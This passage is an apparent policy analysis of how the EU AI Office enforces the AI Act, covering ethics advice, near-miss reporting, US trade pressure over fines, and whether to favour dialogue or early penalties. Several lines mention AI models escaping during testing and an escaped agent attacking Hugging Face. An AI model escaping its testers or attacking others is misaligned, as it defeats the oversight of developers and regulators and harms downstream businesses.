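They argue that lower-risk uses of AI can advance faster, while uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse need stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards. The second group would include an AI agent with access to a hospital's network, and a model whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall such a model.

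The Ethics Advice Mechanism's third recommendation is the most relevant to the AI Office. The Mechanism calls for Europe to expand its ability to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies and non-European actors that develop them, with more technical expertise and better evaluation infrastructure. More staff would help but would not be enough, because a developer that runs its model on its own servers still controls the Office's access to it, and the Office has not yet used its power to demand that access.

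The fourth recommendation covers continuous monitoring, incident reporting, independent evaluations, international cooperation and learning from near misses, or events that almost became accidents. The Code sets no deadline for reporting near misses. Airlines and nuclear plants learn a great deal from near misses, which are far more common than accidents. The AI Office could follow the advice on near misses without a new law, by asking every large provider for a list of them once or twice a year.

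The statement does not bind the Commission and is mostly about principles. But it is harder to dismiss than a letter from campaigners, because the Commission set up both groups to advise it. Officials who want a larger AI Office can cite the statement when staff posts come up in negotiations over the next long-term budget.

### Pressure from Washington and from European governments

The Commission decides the AI Office's cases and also conducts the EU's trade policy. Most of the companies with the most capable models are American, so a fine on one of them could affect trade negotiations unrelated to AI.

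Political pressure on the AI Office is a practical worry. In July 2026 the Commission announced that it would fine Google €890 million for breaching the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms. Soares reported that Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price". The AI Office's powers to fine took effect within days of that threat.

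The Commission has not backed down in any obvious way. It announced the Google fine even though the US government was already criticising its digital rules, and it has since sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. But such a request puts little burden on a company, and a government is unlikely to start a trade dispute over one. The Commission's resolve will become clearer when it has to decide whether to impose a fine or have an American model withdrawn.

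By Christoph's figures, 3% of the turnover of Google's parent company would exceed €9 billion, so the €890 million Google fine is less than 0.3% of that turnover. The amount may simply reflect how serious the breach was, but it shows that the Commission can impose a fine that angers Washington and is still small for the company that pays it.

Political pressure is hard to prove because its most likely effect is that the Commission never opens a case, or leaves one unfinished for years. Outsiders would see the same thing if the Commission lacked evidence or staff. The Commission has no duty to publish its evaluations of models, which makes it even harder to tell which explanation is right.

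An independent agency with its own management board would separate the supervisors further from the trade negotiators. But it would need a new law and several years to set up, and it might still face pressure from national governments, which usually sit on the boards of EU agencies and have their own interests in AI. France and Germany, for example, wanted a higher compute threshold to ease the burden on local firms.

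Supervision by the Commission has advantages too. The EU's data protection law leaves enforcement to 27 national authorities, and Christoph notes that critics have accused some of them of being inconsistent and under-resourced. Under a single supervisor, a large AI developer cannot choose a country with lenient enforcement. The Commission also has more political influence than a small agency would.

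A more modest reform would keep the decision with the Commission but let the AI Office publish its technical findings separately, with trade secrets and dangerous details removed. The commissioners could still decide against a fine for political reasons, but they would have to defend that decision against a public finding that the model was unsafe, which is much more awkward than dropping a case whose findings were never published.

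Pressure also comes from inside Europe. Finland and Estonia want the EU to invest in its own advanced models as an economic priority. Ministers called for a global agreement on AI safety at a meeting in Brussels on 1 December, where Germany's digital minister also said that Europe needed to catch up with the leading developers, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. These aims can coexist with strict supervision, but they could make it tempting to treat a European developer such as Mistral AI more gently.

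That would be a mistake even on purely diplomatic grounds. The best reply to the charge that the EU is robbing American companies is to apply the same rules to everyone. The Commission could give that reply under the Digital Services Act because it had opened cases against TikTok and AliExpress, which have Chinese roots, as well as X and Meta.

### Dialogue or early penalties?

Before enforcement began, SaferAI and other research and civil-society organisations wrote to Virkkunen and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, urging them to use the new powers "with confidence and resolve". The signatories argued that the system would be credible only if the Commission imposed penalties in appropriate cases. Touzet expected the first three to six months to shape enforcement for years, and wanted this message on record before the first decisions. SaferAI is also one of the AI Office's CBRN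 contractors, and helps test models from the companies it wanted the Office to treat more strictly.

The Commission prefers what an official described to Soares as a "constructive dialogue" with providers. One good reason is that the methods for measuring systemic risk are immature, and the Office may learn more from an engineer explaining a test in a meeting than from a lawyer's written reply. Dialogue also encourages companies to report problems early. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their models' attacks before the public knew, and they might be slower to do so next time if the Commission's first response were a fine.

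Some businesses wanted a firmer start. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology companies, complained that Europe had responded to the attack on Hugging Face with "silence". Its members build products on other companies' models and could be the next victims of an escaped agent. The associations of larger companies focused on limiting the Commission's powers and lengthening its deadlines.

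A simple calculation shows why enforcement can change conduct even if the Commission imposes few fines. Suppose a provider could earn an extra €30 million by cutting an external evaluation short and releasing its model a month early, and expects a fine of €200 million if the Commission takes action:

| Chance of a fine, as the provider sees it | Expected fine | Does cutting the test short pay? |
|---|---|---|
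| 5% | €10 million | Yes |
| 15% | €30 million | It makes no difference |
| 25% | €50 million | No |

The likelihood of a fine matters as much as its size. A provider that has never seen the Commission act will probably assume a fine is unlikely. A first case can raise every provider's estimate, which is why Touzet considers the early months so important. Real companies also care about their reputation and access to the European market, so the table understates what they stand to lose.

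The best precedent is the Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened cases early but imposed no fines in the first year. Christoph argues that platforms which might have treated the law as a formality changed their approach once they saw requests for information, preliminary findings and sustained discussions of specific failures. If he is right, formal action can influence companies well before any fine. But his argument rests on his own reading of events, and he does not measure how much the platforms' services improved.

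The first months under the AI Act suggest the same. The Commission asked more than 30 companies about their training data after voluntary talks had failed to reach them, and only a formal request could require them to answer. The providers that received the August safety questions all replied without being fined, although the threat of a fine may have helped.

Dialogue can also produce enforceable commitments if the Commission makes them binding. Christoph thinks this could become a powerful tool if the Office uses it early and openly. If the talks yield only vague assurances, he expects providers to conclude that the Office wants to avoid confrontation. A commitment to keep complete network records of every agent test, with a deadline and an outside check, would be more useful than a promise to strengthen oversight.

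An early fine is also risky if the legal basis is weak. If the Commission fined OpenAI over the escape of an unreleased model, and the EU courts then ruled that the Act does not cover models in testing, other companies would learn that they could safely ignore part of the law. The AI Office's small team would also have spent years on a case it lost. A clearer breach, such as a misleading answer or a missing Model Report for a model on sale, would make a safer first case.

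The evidence favours opening formal cases early but fining companies only for breaches that the Commission can prove. The Commission can still discuss problems with companies, particularly those that report their own mistakes and can show what they have changed.
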